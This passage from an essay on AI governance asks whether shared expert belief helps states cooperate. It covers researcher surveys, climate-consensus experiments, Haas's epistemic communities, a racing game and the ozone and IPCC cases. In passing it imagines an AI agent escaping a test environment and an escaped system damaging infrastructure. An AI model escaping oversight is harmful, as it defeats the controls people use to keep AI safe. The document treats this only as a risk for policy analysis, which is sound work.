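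The clusters overlap more than this suggests. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to be sceptics. Among those at least fairly familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Sixty-three per cent of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

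Worry about AI could equally lead people to read about AI safety. In a survey about astrology, people who knew its terms would believe in it more, but this wouldn't show that astronomers were ignorant of anything important.

The results fit a selection effect fairly well. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The sample included very few safety researchers (their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests seven people), and most of them came from the fellowship where Field did the project. They were far more worried than the other respondents. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone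 else.

If ignorance were the main cause, information should change people's minds. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention extreme risk. Their opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

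*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate at the Harvard event rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and a two-sided discussion, and that people who knew less beforehand shifted more. This looks like an effect of information, but the audience had chosen to attend, and few of them probably resembled a machine-learning professor with settled views.

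The vocabulary test also underestimates what sceptics understand. Fifty-one per cent of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, although most of them barely knew the term. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too. Field's data don't justify treating sceptics as uninformed, although unfamiliarity probably explains some of their doubt.

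### How much dissent a consensus can bear

Climate science offers the best evidence on what people do when they hear that experts agree. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, people had underestimated the agreement by 12 points on average, and by 21 in the Chinese sample. (These were online convenience samples, so they can't rank countries.)

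The message changed people's estimates of the scientific consensus much more than their own beliefs, worry or support for public action. It raised estimates of the consensus by a Cohen's *d* of 0.47, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. An effect of that size puts the average person who saw the message above about 68 per cent of those who didn't. Belief that the climate is changing rose by only 0.06, belief that humans are the cause by 0.10, and worry by 0.05, which puts the average person above 52 per cent of the comparison group. Support for public action rose by 0.02, and there was weak evidence that the true effect was zero.

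A second version, which added that 88 per cent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, made people no more worried and no more supportive of action than the first. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people may already have known this, or that 88 per cent wasn't convincing enough, as earlier studies had found that even a little visible dissent among scientists can weaken a message.

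No claim about extreme risk in the surveys of AI researchers comes near 88 per cent agreement. The most widely supported, at 77 per cent in Field's survey, is that researchers should be concerned, which is a weak claim. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment closer to this situation, in which some people were told that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed and others that 63 per cent did. Such a message can strengthen or weaken people's beliefs. In the 27-country test, people's average guess beforehand was about 85 per cent, so most of them would have taken a figure of 63 per cent as a sign that scientists disagreed more than they had thought.

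But acting on a risk requires less agreement among experts than establishing a fact. Suppose ten engineers inspect a bridge, and five of them see a 10 per cent chance that it will collapse this year while the other five see none. An official who trusts them equally should put the chance at 5 per cent, and would close the bridge even though half the engineers see no risk. Halting AI development, however, may let a rival get ahead, so an official would need more confidence in the estimate, and in the rival, than a highways department would.

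Also, these climate experiments tested members of the public, whereas officials have staff and can ask the dissenters for their reasons. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) tested elected officials in American state and local government. Officials in both parties updated their positions in response to expert evidence, whether or not it was favourable. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues) found the study almost perfectly replicable. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports a newer experiment in which strong evidence shifted local officials' attitudes.

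This is more encouraging than the results for the public, but the officials faced easier questions. In *What policymakers want* (2026), for example, 1,713 local policymakers weighed evidence about whether to expand a policy. Such a policy has usually been tried somewhere, and a county that turns it down doesn't give its neighbour power over it. A diplomat considering a limit on AI has no trial to look at, and may get the warning partly from scientists who work for a rival country. An experiment could test how much the source matters by showing officials the same warning signed by scientists from their own country, a rival country, or both.

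## How shared expert belief can change what states do

A county official who is persuaded by evidence can often act on it directly, but a foreign minister who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous still has to persuade the rest of the government, and then a rival government. The best-known account of how experts get states to agree is Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities, which he set out in *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), the theory developed little over the next two decades.

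### Who belongs to an epistemic community

Haas requires the members of an epistemic community to share causal beliefs, tests of validity, a policy aim, and values that give them a reason to act.

His definition excludes many groups that lobby governments. In the politics of whaling, for example, Haas separates the scientists who study whales from the industry's managers and from environmental campaigners. He expects the scientists to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. A profession isn't an epistemic community either, because its members may want different things. Keynesian economists could therefore be an epistemic community, but economists as a whole are not.

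By this definition, AI researchers as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community. They disagree about whether AI should advance faster or slower, and they have no agreed test for claims about extreme risk. The scientists who keep signing IDAIS statements come closer to being one, since they share a policy project and a rough account of the danger. They also have competitors. *The global governance of … what exactly?* (Schopmans, 2026) describes several epistemic communities that have fought over what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it.

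An expert community can probably be influential without being unanimous, as long as its members give officials compatible advice. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) suggests that the American experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals.

A belief that experts share can influence governments and still be wrong. Haas's theory is about whether governments take experts' advice, and he says explicitly that agreement among experts doesn't guarantee truth.

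### From uncertainty to a lasting policy

The process starts when officials don't know what to do. In Haas's account, they may be uncertain because a policy's results depend heavily on what other states choose, or because its consequences are many and hard to estimate. This makes it hard to tell who will gain, who their allies are, or whether their usual procedures still work.

Policymakers may not notice how little they understand until a crisis forces them to. Experts can cause such a crisis by publishing a finding that alarms the public.

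Officials then look for advice, and Haas says they need an account of how a process works, how it connects to other processes and what would follow from different actions. He contrasts this with guesses about other states' intentions or the probability of discrete events. Most surveys of AI researchers collect guesses about probability. A minister who hears that the median researcher sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe learns that the subject is serious, but not which policy would help. An explanation of how an AI agent got out of a test environment, and what would have stopped it, is more useful for writing a rule.

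Experts can change what a government thinks its interests are by explaining cause and effect. A government that sees AI purely as a source of wealth and military strength will want to build the best systems first and will welcome its rival's accidents. If its advisers convince it that an escaped AI system could damage its own hospitals and power stations, it has a selfish reason to want its rival's laboratories to be safe. Experts also narrow officials' choices by telling them which options won't work.

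Finally, governments hire some of these experts to work in ministries, regulators and international secretariats. There the experts write rules, brief new ministers and deal with foreign counterparts who understand the problem the same way. Their work keeps a policy going after the crisis that produced it has passed. Haas thinks such cooperation can continue even after the states that originally pushed for it have lost the power to impose it.

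The account is least developed in the area where AI would test it most. Haas acknowledges that earlier work on expert consensus had not explained how a reluctant state comes to accept a view that contradicts its idea of its own interests. States have also reacted differently to the same evidence, and he cites research on how American and British regulators assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin.

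Expert consensus can also discourage cooperation. When governments tried to coordinate commodity trade, experts were coming to believe that it would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. Experts who agreed that AI was dangerous but thought no treaty could reduce the danger would have a similar effect.

### The Mediterranean case

In the mid-1970s, coastal states negotiated the Mediterranean Action Plan to protect the sea from pollution. Haas's study of the plan, *Do regimes matter?*, is probably the clearest example of his theory. He argued that governments complied because the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then steered their governments towards new objectives. The experts worked together across borders, which helped to align their countries' policies.

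Governments made an agreement before the experts had convinced all of them. The agreement strengthened the experts, who then changed what governments did. The early protocols, in 1976, covered dumping from ships and aircraft and cooperation in emergencies such as oil spills. A later one covered pollution from land, and so applied to countries' own factories and sewers. A modest agreement may therefore be worth having partly because it puts experts in government posts.

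The experts also had help from natural scientists who shared some, but not all, of their beliefs and policy concerns. An effective coalition can be broader than the epistemic community at its centre.

It is hard to know how much credit the experts deserve, though. Governments that gave ecologists important posts may already have cared more about pollution, in which case the appointments were a result of the change rather than its cause. Similar policies don't prove that the water became cleaner. The case was also easier than AI in at least one respect, because a country that treated its sewage while its neighbour did not might resent the expense but did not make itself vulnerable to that neighbour.

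### Other reasons why states agree

Someone who doubts Haas's theory can explain the same agreements without giving experts much of a role.

States may agree to a text because it requires little of them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that fewer than a quarter of them had since worked with UNESCO on the tools it proposed for putting the recommendation into practice. The others faced no penalty, because the recommendation isn't binding. Near-universal agreement on a non-binding text is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

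A powerful state that wants an agreement may also push other states into it. Haas largely accepts this as a limit on his theory. He concludes from G. John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War that experts could reach agreement only in areas away from the main political struggle. AI is close to the centre of today's main political struggle. Roberts and colleagues argue that states see AI as a source of competitive advantage, and note that a Chinese delegate told the first UN Security Council meeting on AI that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

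Leaders may also have already chosen a policy and want experts to make it respectable. Those who want to do nothing can use experts' uncertainty to justify waiting, and leaders can share the blame with experts if a policy fails. But Haas points out that experts invited for political reasons sometimes take a policy further than the leaders intended. So even if a government had made up its mind before asking for advice, the advice may still have had an effect later.

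These explanations predict different things:

| If the main reason was that... | ...then one would expect |
|---|---|
| experts changed officials' minds | governments to shift after experts gain access, and the terms to follow the experts' account of the cause |
| agreement was cheap | governments to sign once costs fall, with or without access for experts, and to avoid the expensive clauses |
| a powerful state wanted it | others to move after threats or payments, and to lose interest when these stop |
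| experts were convenient | records to show the policy before the advice, and leaders to ignore the same experts when they object |

Haas proposes comparing officials' beliefs and behaviour within one country over time, and between countries where an expert community was active and countries where it wasn't. This is a sensible test of expert influence, but few studies can apply it properly. Cross notes that most research on epistemic communities covers single cases, mostly involving scientists. A study of one successful treaty can trace who spoke to whom, but it can't show what would have happened without the experts. Studying failures helps with this, especially cases where the experts agreed and had access but governments still refused.

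More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. Experts might persuade only the most powerful state, which then puts pressure on the others. Or they might invent a cheap substitute for a harmful product, and states then sign a treaty because the substitute has lowered the cost of complying. In the second example, the experts' technical work made the difference, and their shared concern may have had little to do with it.

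### A game with two states

Even if experts change a government's beliefs, the government still has to consider what its rival will do. A simple game shows how much a change in beliefs alone can affect what governments do. The numbers below are illustrative.

Two states each choose to restrain their most dangerous AI work or to race. If both restrain, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. If either state races, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster in which each loses 50, so each loses 50*p* on average.

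| One state's payoff | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 6 | 0 − 50*p* |
| It races | 10 − 50*p* | 4 − 50*p* |

If a state expects its rival to show restraint, racing gains it 4 but loses it 50*p*, so racing is better if *p* is below 8 per cent. If it expects its rival to race, racing is always better, because the danger exists either way and joining in gains it 4. Below 8 per cent, each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

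When *p* is above 8 per cent, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint gives it an average of 6*q* − 50*p*(1 − *q*), and racing gives it 4 + 6*q* − 50*p*. Restraint is at least as good when 50*pq* ≥ 4, or *q* ≥ 0.08/*p*. A state therefore needs to be at least 80 per cent confident in its rival's restraint if *p* is 10 per cent, but only 40 per cent confident if *p* is 20 per cent.

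If expert warnings raised both governments' estimates from 5 to 20 per cent, restraint would go from never being worthwhile to being worthwhile when the governments moderately trust each other.

But both states must be convinced. Suppose one state believes *p* is 20 per cent while its rival believes it is 5 per cent. The rival will race. If the worried state knows this, it will race too, despite its sincere fear of disaster, because it expects −6 from racing and −10 from restraint.

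Convincing both sides may not be enough either. If both believe *p* is 20 per cent, but each sees only a 30 per cent chance that the other has been convinced, that chance is below the required 40 per cent and both race despite fearing disaster. A joint assessment by scientists whom both governments trust could help by showing each government what the other's advisers think.

Shared expert belief would not remove the need for verification. A government that privately puts the probability that racing causes a disaster (*p*) at 5 per cent would benefit from claiming to believe it is 20 per cent. If its rival then held back, the government could race and expect a payoff of 7.5 instead of 1.5. The rival therefore has reason to discount such claims, however well they match the science. Even if both states were certain that racing would cause a disaster, each would still need 8 per cent confidence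 that the other would hold back.

Good verification, by contrast, can make up for a lack of belief. If each state could immediately see that the other had started to race, and respond in kind, neither could expect to race alone. Each would be choosing between 6 for mutual restraint and 4 − 50*p* for mutual racing, so restraint would be better even if *p* were zero.

Belief may still help states accept verification. Finke argues that governments accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, despite the intrusion on their sovereignty, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

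### What the result depends on

The most important assumption in this game is that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is *p* when one state races and 2*p* when both do. A state whose rival is racing then gets −50*p* from restraint and 4 − 100*p* from racing too. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above 8 per cent, whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions. A second reckless laboratory adds another place where something can go wrong, and competition may make both laboratories hastier, but a state that stops can't remove the risk its rival creates.

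The 8 per cent line is the 4 points a state gains by racing alone divided by the 50 it loses in a disaster. If it lost 500 instead, the line would fall to 0.8 per cent. Governments could agree on the probability of a disaster and still act differently because they disagree about how bad it would be or how valuable it is to win.

The confidence a state needs also depends on how bad it is to come second. If a state that restrained alone got 3 instead of 0, then at *p* = 10 per cent it would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would also restrain, rather than 80 per cent. Measures that make being behind less frightening, such as guaranteed access to some of the technology, could therefore reduce how much states need to trust each other.

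Finally, the game's payoffs make mutual restraint better than a mutual race even without a disaster. A government that expects enormous benefits from AI may disagree. If it valued a mutual race at 8, it would prefer mutual restraint only when *p* was above 4 per cent, even with perfect verification. Experts would then have to convince it of the danger before it had any reason to negotiate.

This analysis assumes that a government could get a value for *p* from its advisers. With the payoffs above, a government that listened to the least worried quarter of ESPAI respondents would race. One that listened to the most worried quarter, who put the risk at 25 per cent or more, would show restraint if it were 32 per cent confident that its rival would too.

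### What happens when nobody knows where the danger starts

In the game, any racing at all is dangerous. Many hazards become dangerous when people's combined actions pass a threshold, and scientists may not know where that threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in the experiment in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the pool didn't reach a threshold, every member lost money. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but they didn't have to keep the pledge. The organisers never mentioned climate change, so the results should apply to other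 collective dangers too.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions, with ten groups in each. In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other three, the students made their choices before a computerised wheel picked the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both.

| Version | Average pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
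| Only the loss uncertain | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 77.2 chips | No group avoided it |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 chips | No group avoided it |

When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was inevitable. The other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss, and all four suffered it. The students' pledges did not predict this. On average, groups with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than groups with a known one but contributed about half as much. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one person gave far less than promised.

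The reason is that a student who holds back ends up with less money when the threshold is known, but can expect more when it is uncertain. With a known threshold of 150, each student can give 15 chips and end up with €32.50. A student who gives nothing while the others give 15 makes the group miss the threshold and ends up with €22.75. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, and everyone gives all 20 chips to be safe, each student gets €30. A student who keeps the ten expensive chips raises the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points and can expect €38. If everyone keeps them, the pool falls to 100, disaster is certain and each student gets €20.

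With a known threshold, the danger itself punishes cheating. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this as nature enforcing the agreement.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how precisely scientists must locate the threshold, using a game in which 500 students faced thresholds known with different precision. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the 5 cents it would have earned. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *w* chips, holding it back also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Holding back therefore pays when *w* is more than about 15.8.

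The results fit this prediction well. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups contributed enough to be safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, or between 135 and 165, no group avoided the loss. (The figures for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the range from 100 to 200 match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups.) Scientists could therefore narrow the range greatly, from 100 chips to 20, without producing cooperation.

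In similar experiments, players facing an uncertain threshold still contributed more than players facing no threshold at all. Cooperation was worse when players didn't even know the odds of each possible threshold, although early offers to share the burden fairly helped.

The participants were students playing once for small sums, and they all accepted the organisers' description of the danger. Governments can bargain for years, reward each other and punish cheats, but they also argue about whether the danger exists, which no student had any reason to do. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation in the experiment, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was serious. The result therefore doesn't show that governments would cooperate if some of their experts thought the loss might be zero.

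### Whether AI has a threshold that experts could find

AI would resemble the version with a known threshold only if disaster followed beyond some level of development and experts knew where that level was. So far, nobody seems to have shown either. The start of automated self-improvement is the most plausible candidate for such a threshold, but researchers disagree about whether it would lead to an explosion in capability and about how to recognise that it had begun. Other harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, may worsen gradually. Roberts and colleagues call AI "a set of loosely connected problems", which suggests several thresholds or none.

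Governments could set a threshold themselves, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a model. This would be easy to define, but because training methods keep improving, a fixed amount of computing power would not correspond to a fixed level of danger. Finke finds a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, which is also the problem with concrete red lines for automated AI research.

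He considers letting a council of experts decide when it is safe to relax a limit. The council might estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might reject its answer because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or are more or less cautious. They might then see the council as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to join. Governments could be more likely to accept the council if it answered narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems agreed in advance.

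Experts can probably also agree on whether a model has some capabilities, such as carrying out a particular cyberattack without help. Such a test would give negotiators a definite limit to write into an agreement, but a model passing it would not cause the disaster that makes the experimental threshold so effective. A state that crosses such a line without a catastrophe, as may already have happened with the IDAIS red line on cyberattacks, may conclude that the line was too strict.

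When the natural consequences of crossing a limit don't deter states, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend building penalties into the treaty, citing the trade restrictions in the ozone agreement. The IDAIS proposal to enforce red lines through market access used the same idea. Scientists can suggest such penalties, but governments have to be willing to impose them on each other.

### Five conditions to look for

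The theory, the game and the experiments suggest five conditions under which shared expert belief is most likely to help states agree. Not every agreement needs all five. An incident channel needs little verification, for example, while a ban on the most powerful systems probably needs all of them. Some conditions may develop because of an agreement instead of preceding it, as the experts' influence partly did in the Mediterranean, so it helps to check which came first in any past case.

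1. **Agreement on cause and remedy.** Experts agree on what produces the harm and on a measure that would reduce it. Shared worry alone gives officials nothing to negotiate about.
2. **Access to officials on both sides.** Each government hears the same account from experts it trusts, and has some reason to think that the other government believes it too.
3. **Bearable cost.** What a state gives up is small enough, compared with the harm it expects to avoid, that its leaders can defend the agreement at home. If the cost is close to zero, though, the experts may not have been needed.
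4. **Verification.** Each side can detect cheating early enough to respond. The more a state would lose by being the only one to comply, the more reliable and the faster this has to be.
5. **An event that opens the way.** An accident, a discovery or a crisis makes officials doubt their existing policy while the experts have a proposal ready. Without one, even a well-connected group of experts may wait years for anyone to act on its advice.

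## Scientific consensus in the ozone and climate agreements

People who hope that scientists can bring governments together usually cite the ozone layer, while skeptics cite climate change. Scientists warned about both problems, international assessments backed the warnings, and the affected industries resisted. Governments then banned most of the chemicals that destroy ozone, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising.

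Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that scientists have studied carbon dioxide's effect on the climate since the nineteenth century, but only began to study threats to the ozone layer seriously in the early 1970s. If scientific agreement were enough to make governments act, one would expect action on climate to have been at least as likely as action on ozone.

### How governments came to ban CFCs

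The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Companies once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction.

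Molina and Rowland had not measured any ozone loss, but the American public took their warning seriously. Consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans. Scientists agreed that year only that CFCs were "a potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger", in a description quoted by Christie (2009) in *The scientific consensus*.

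Most European governments thought the evidence was too speculative to justify the cost. Britain earned a lot of foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). American officials had doubts too, and in 1982 some US negotiators indicated that they would not have supported the spray-can ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

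In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which urged states to control CFC emissions but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air movement.

Scientists agreed more about future ozone loss than about what had already happened. In 1986 a detailed review by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. But when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not settled what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, or whether ozone was already declining worldwide. The Protocol still required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, a related group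 of chemicals, from 1992.

The proof came soon afterwards. Research aircraft flying into the hole during the same weeks found that ozone dropped sharply where a chlorine compound from the suspected reaction rose, but the scientists announced this only after the signing. In 1988 a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone was declining worldwide. Sunstein lists the panel among the influences on the Montreal negotiations, but it reported too late to affect them. He also says it blamed CFCs for the hole, whereas Grundmann says it reached no consensus on causes. They may be describing different findings, since the panel was much surer about the cause of the Antarctic hole than about the cause of the smaller worldwide decline.

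In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of several CFCs. The European Community, which had wanted only a freeze three years earlier, now sought a clear timetable. According to IGSD's *Lessons from the Stratospheric Ozone Layer Protection for Climate*, countries have since phased out almost 100 substances under the Protocol.

### Why governments agreed on ozone

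Peter Haas used ozone as a case study for his theory of epistemic communities. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), he credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with gathering information, passing it to governments and manufacturers, and helping them write policies.

The Montreal negotiations fit Haas's account fairly well. The United States had proposed cuts of 95 per cent and the Europeans a freeze, so the 50 per cent cut was a compromise. Sunstein quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who thought the most important factor was that a group of activist American officials took an extreme position and held it for months. If they had asked for less, the compromise would probably have been weaker. Haas's account explains less well why European governments resisted for so long when they could read the same science.

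Sunstein's explanation is that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain enormously from it. He contrasts this with American estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the climate agreement of 1997:

| Estimates for the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
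| Benefits if the United States complies alone | $1,373 billion | about zero |

The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and most of the benefit was prevented skin cancer. The EPA projected that without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. The forecast is hard to take literally, but benefits a hundred times smaller would still have exceeded the costs.

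The last row of the table shows that cutting CFCs was worth it for the United States whatever other countries did, so the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for that country. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because the same projections put global ozone loss by 2100 at 50 per cent without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the Protocol.

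There is some direct evidence that these estimates mattered. In 1987 the EPA wanted strong controls, but the White House budget office was sceptical. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described a favourable study by the president's economic advisers as a "major break" in that dispute. The United States had been asking for international controls since 1983, so the study can't explain why the country first sought them. But the study probably influenced how strong a set of controls the country would support.

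Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's account of the role of cost-benefit analysis. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that the method is reliable at all. Even if Sunstein is right, the scientists still mattered, because nobody could have put a value on preventing those cancers without a theory linking spray cans to ozone loss and ozone loss to skin cancer.

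The low estimate of costs depended on industry. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, so negotiators had few producers to deal with. The American companies had already lost most of their spray-can market to the 1978 ban, and complained that European competitors now had an unfair advantage. They had also begun looking for substitutes. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein thinks DuPont was probably concerned about its reputation and saw a chance to sell the replacements. European officials suspected that American companies had developed substitutes in secret.

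Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies had power because they controlled the technology. He accepts that there is some truth in the common assumption that governments set environmental rules and companies then invent ways to meet them, but argues that it overlooks this power. In the case of CFCs, governments and companies influenced each other. The 1978 ban gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes, and their progress made a stricter agreement easier to accept.

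Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need more as people bought refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had caused more than 90 per cent of the problem. The Protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them. More than half of the 60 or so countries at the Montreal meeting were developing ones, and their demands changed the terms, so Grundmann's claim that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty seems too strong.

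The Protocol also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Without these restrictions, a company could have moved its CFC production to a country outside the agreement and sold the chemicals to the rest of the world. The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on this danger than Sunstein does. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing access to more markets.

These explanations mostly support each other. Scientists identified the danger and a few committed officials pushed for strict limits, but those limits had become cheap to meet. The same scientists and officials would have been much less likely to get a 50 per cent cut if the substitutes had looked expensive.

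### How the IPCC works

Many of the people involved in the ozone agreement thought it had succeeded because scientists presented a united position. In an interview introduced by Gibson (2015), Robert Watson, who led ozone assessments and later chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes how people came to believe that ozone policy needed a single international assessment. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 to do something similar for the climate. In *Ozone and climate*, Grundmann argues that the IPCC's architects wrongly assumed that ambitious policy requires a scientific consensus.

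The IPCC's members are governments, and its authors assess published research instead of doing new experiments. According to its own procedures (IPCC, 2013), a major report goes through these steps:

1. Experts draft an outline, and governments decide whether to commission the report and what it should cover.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses among them and other experts, aiming for a range of views and regions.
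3. The authors write a first draft. They must identify rival views that have significant scientific support.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.
5. Governments accept the full report as a balanced account, without debating each line.
6. Governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line.

In the last and most unusual step, delegates meet for about five days and work through some 30 pages projected on a screen, according to the study *The Politics of Approval*. Any government can object to a sentence. The scientists who wrote it then explain the evidence and judge whether a proposed change fits the full report. They can stop delegates from contradicting the research, but can't always stop them from making a sentence vaguer or removing it.

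Meetings to approve IPCC findings can be bad-tempered. The 1990 meeting on the panel's overall findings ended a day late, at four in the morning, with many of the delegates on the front podium shouting at each other. The Americans wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted the text to mention possible benefits for farming. More recently, EcoWatch claimed in *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers weakened the summary of the IPCC's sixth round of reports.

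This process probably makes the summaries more cautious than their authors would like, but it also makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss later. Once Saudi Arabia has approved a sentence about fossil fuels, for example, other oil exporters can't easily call it environmentalist propaganda.

Governments don't take part equally, however. Of 177 countries that attended at least one of the final sessions studied in *The Politics of Approval*, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who couldn't attend side meetings held at the same time. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the scientists who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds. A country with few authors and only one delegate has less reason to regard the result as its own.

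Governments also influence what scientists study. Researchers had paid little attention to a 1.5 °C limit on warming before countries wrote it into the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments then invited the IPCC to report on it, and the limit became a major subject of research.

### Firmer science and rising emissions

The IPCC has become steadily more certain that people are warming the planet, but the treaties have not become steadily stricter:

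| IPCC report | Conclusion about the human role | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could still be largely natural | Framework Convention (1992), with no numerical limits |
| 1995 | Evidence suggests a discernible human influence | Kyoto Protocol (1997), with binding limits for richer countries |
| 2001 | Human activity likely caused most recent warming | Kyoto took effect (2005) without the United States |
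| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90 per cent) | Failed to agree on new terms in Copenhagen (2009) |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95 per cent) | Paris Agreement (2015), with targets that each country chooses |
| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal | Revised their own pledges |

Kyoto, the climate treaty with the strictest form of commitment, followed one of the IPCC's weakest statements about the cause of warming. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. By the time the IPCC was almost certain of the cause, governments had gone back to voluntary targets.

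Kyoto was also easy for some countries to meet. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but they had already fallen by about 30 per cent because of its economic troubles, so it could sell its unused permits. Between 1990 and 2003 the emissions of industrialised countries fell by 5.9 per cent, but Sunstein attributes most of the reductions to economic distress in central and eastern Europe. Over the same period, emissions rose by 24 per cent in Canada and 42 per cent in Spain.

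He expected most EU countries to miss their targets. The EU countries with a joint target eventually met it, partly because of the recession after 2008. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. It later joined the Paris Agreement, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

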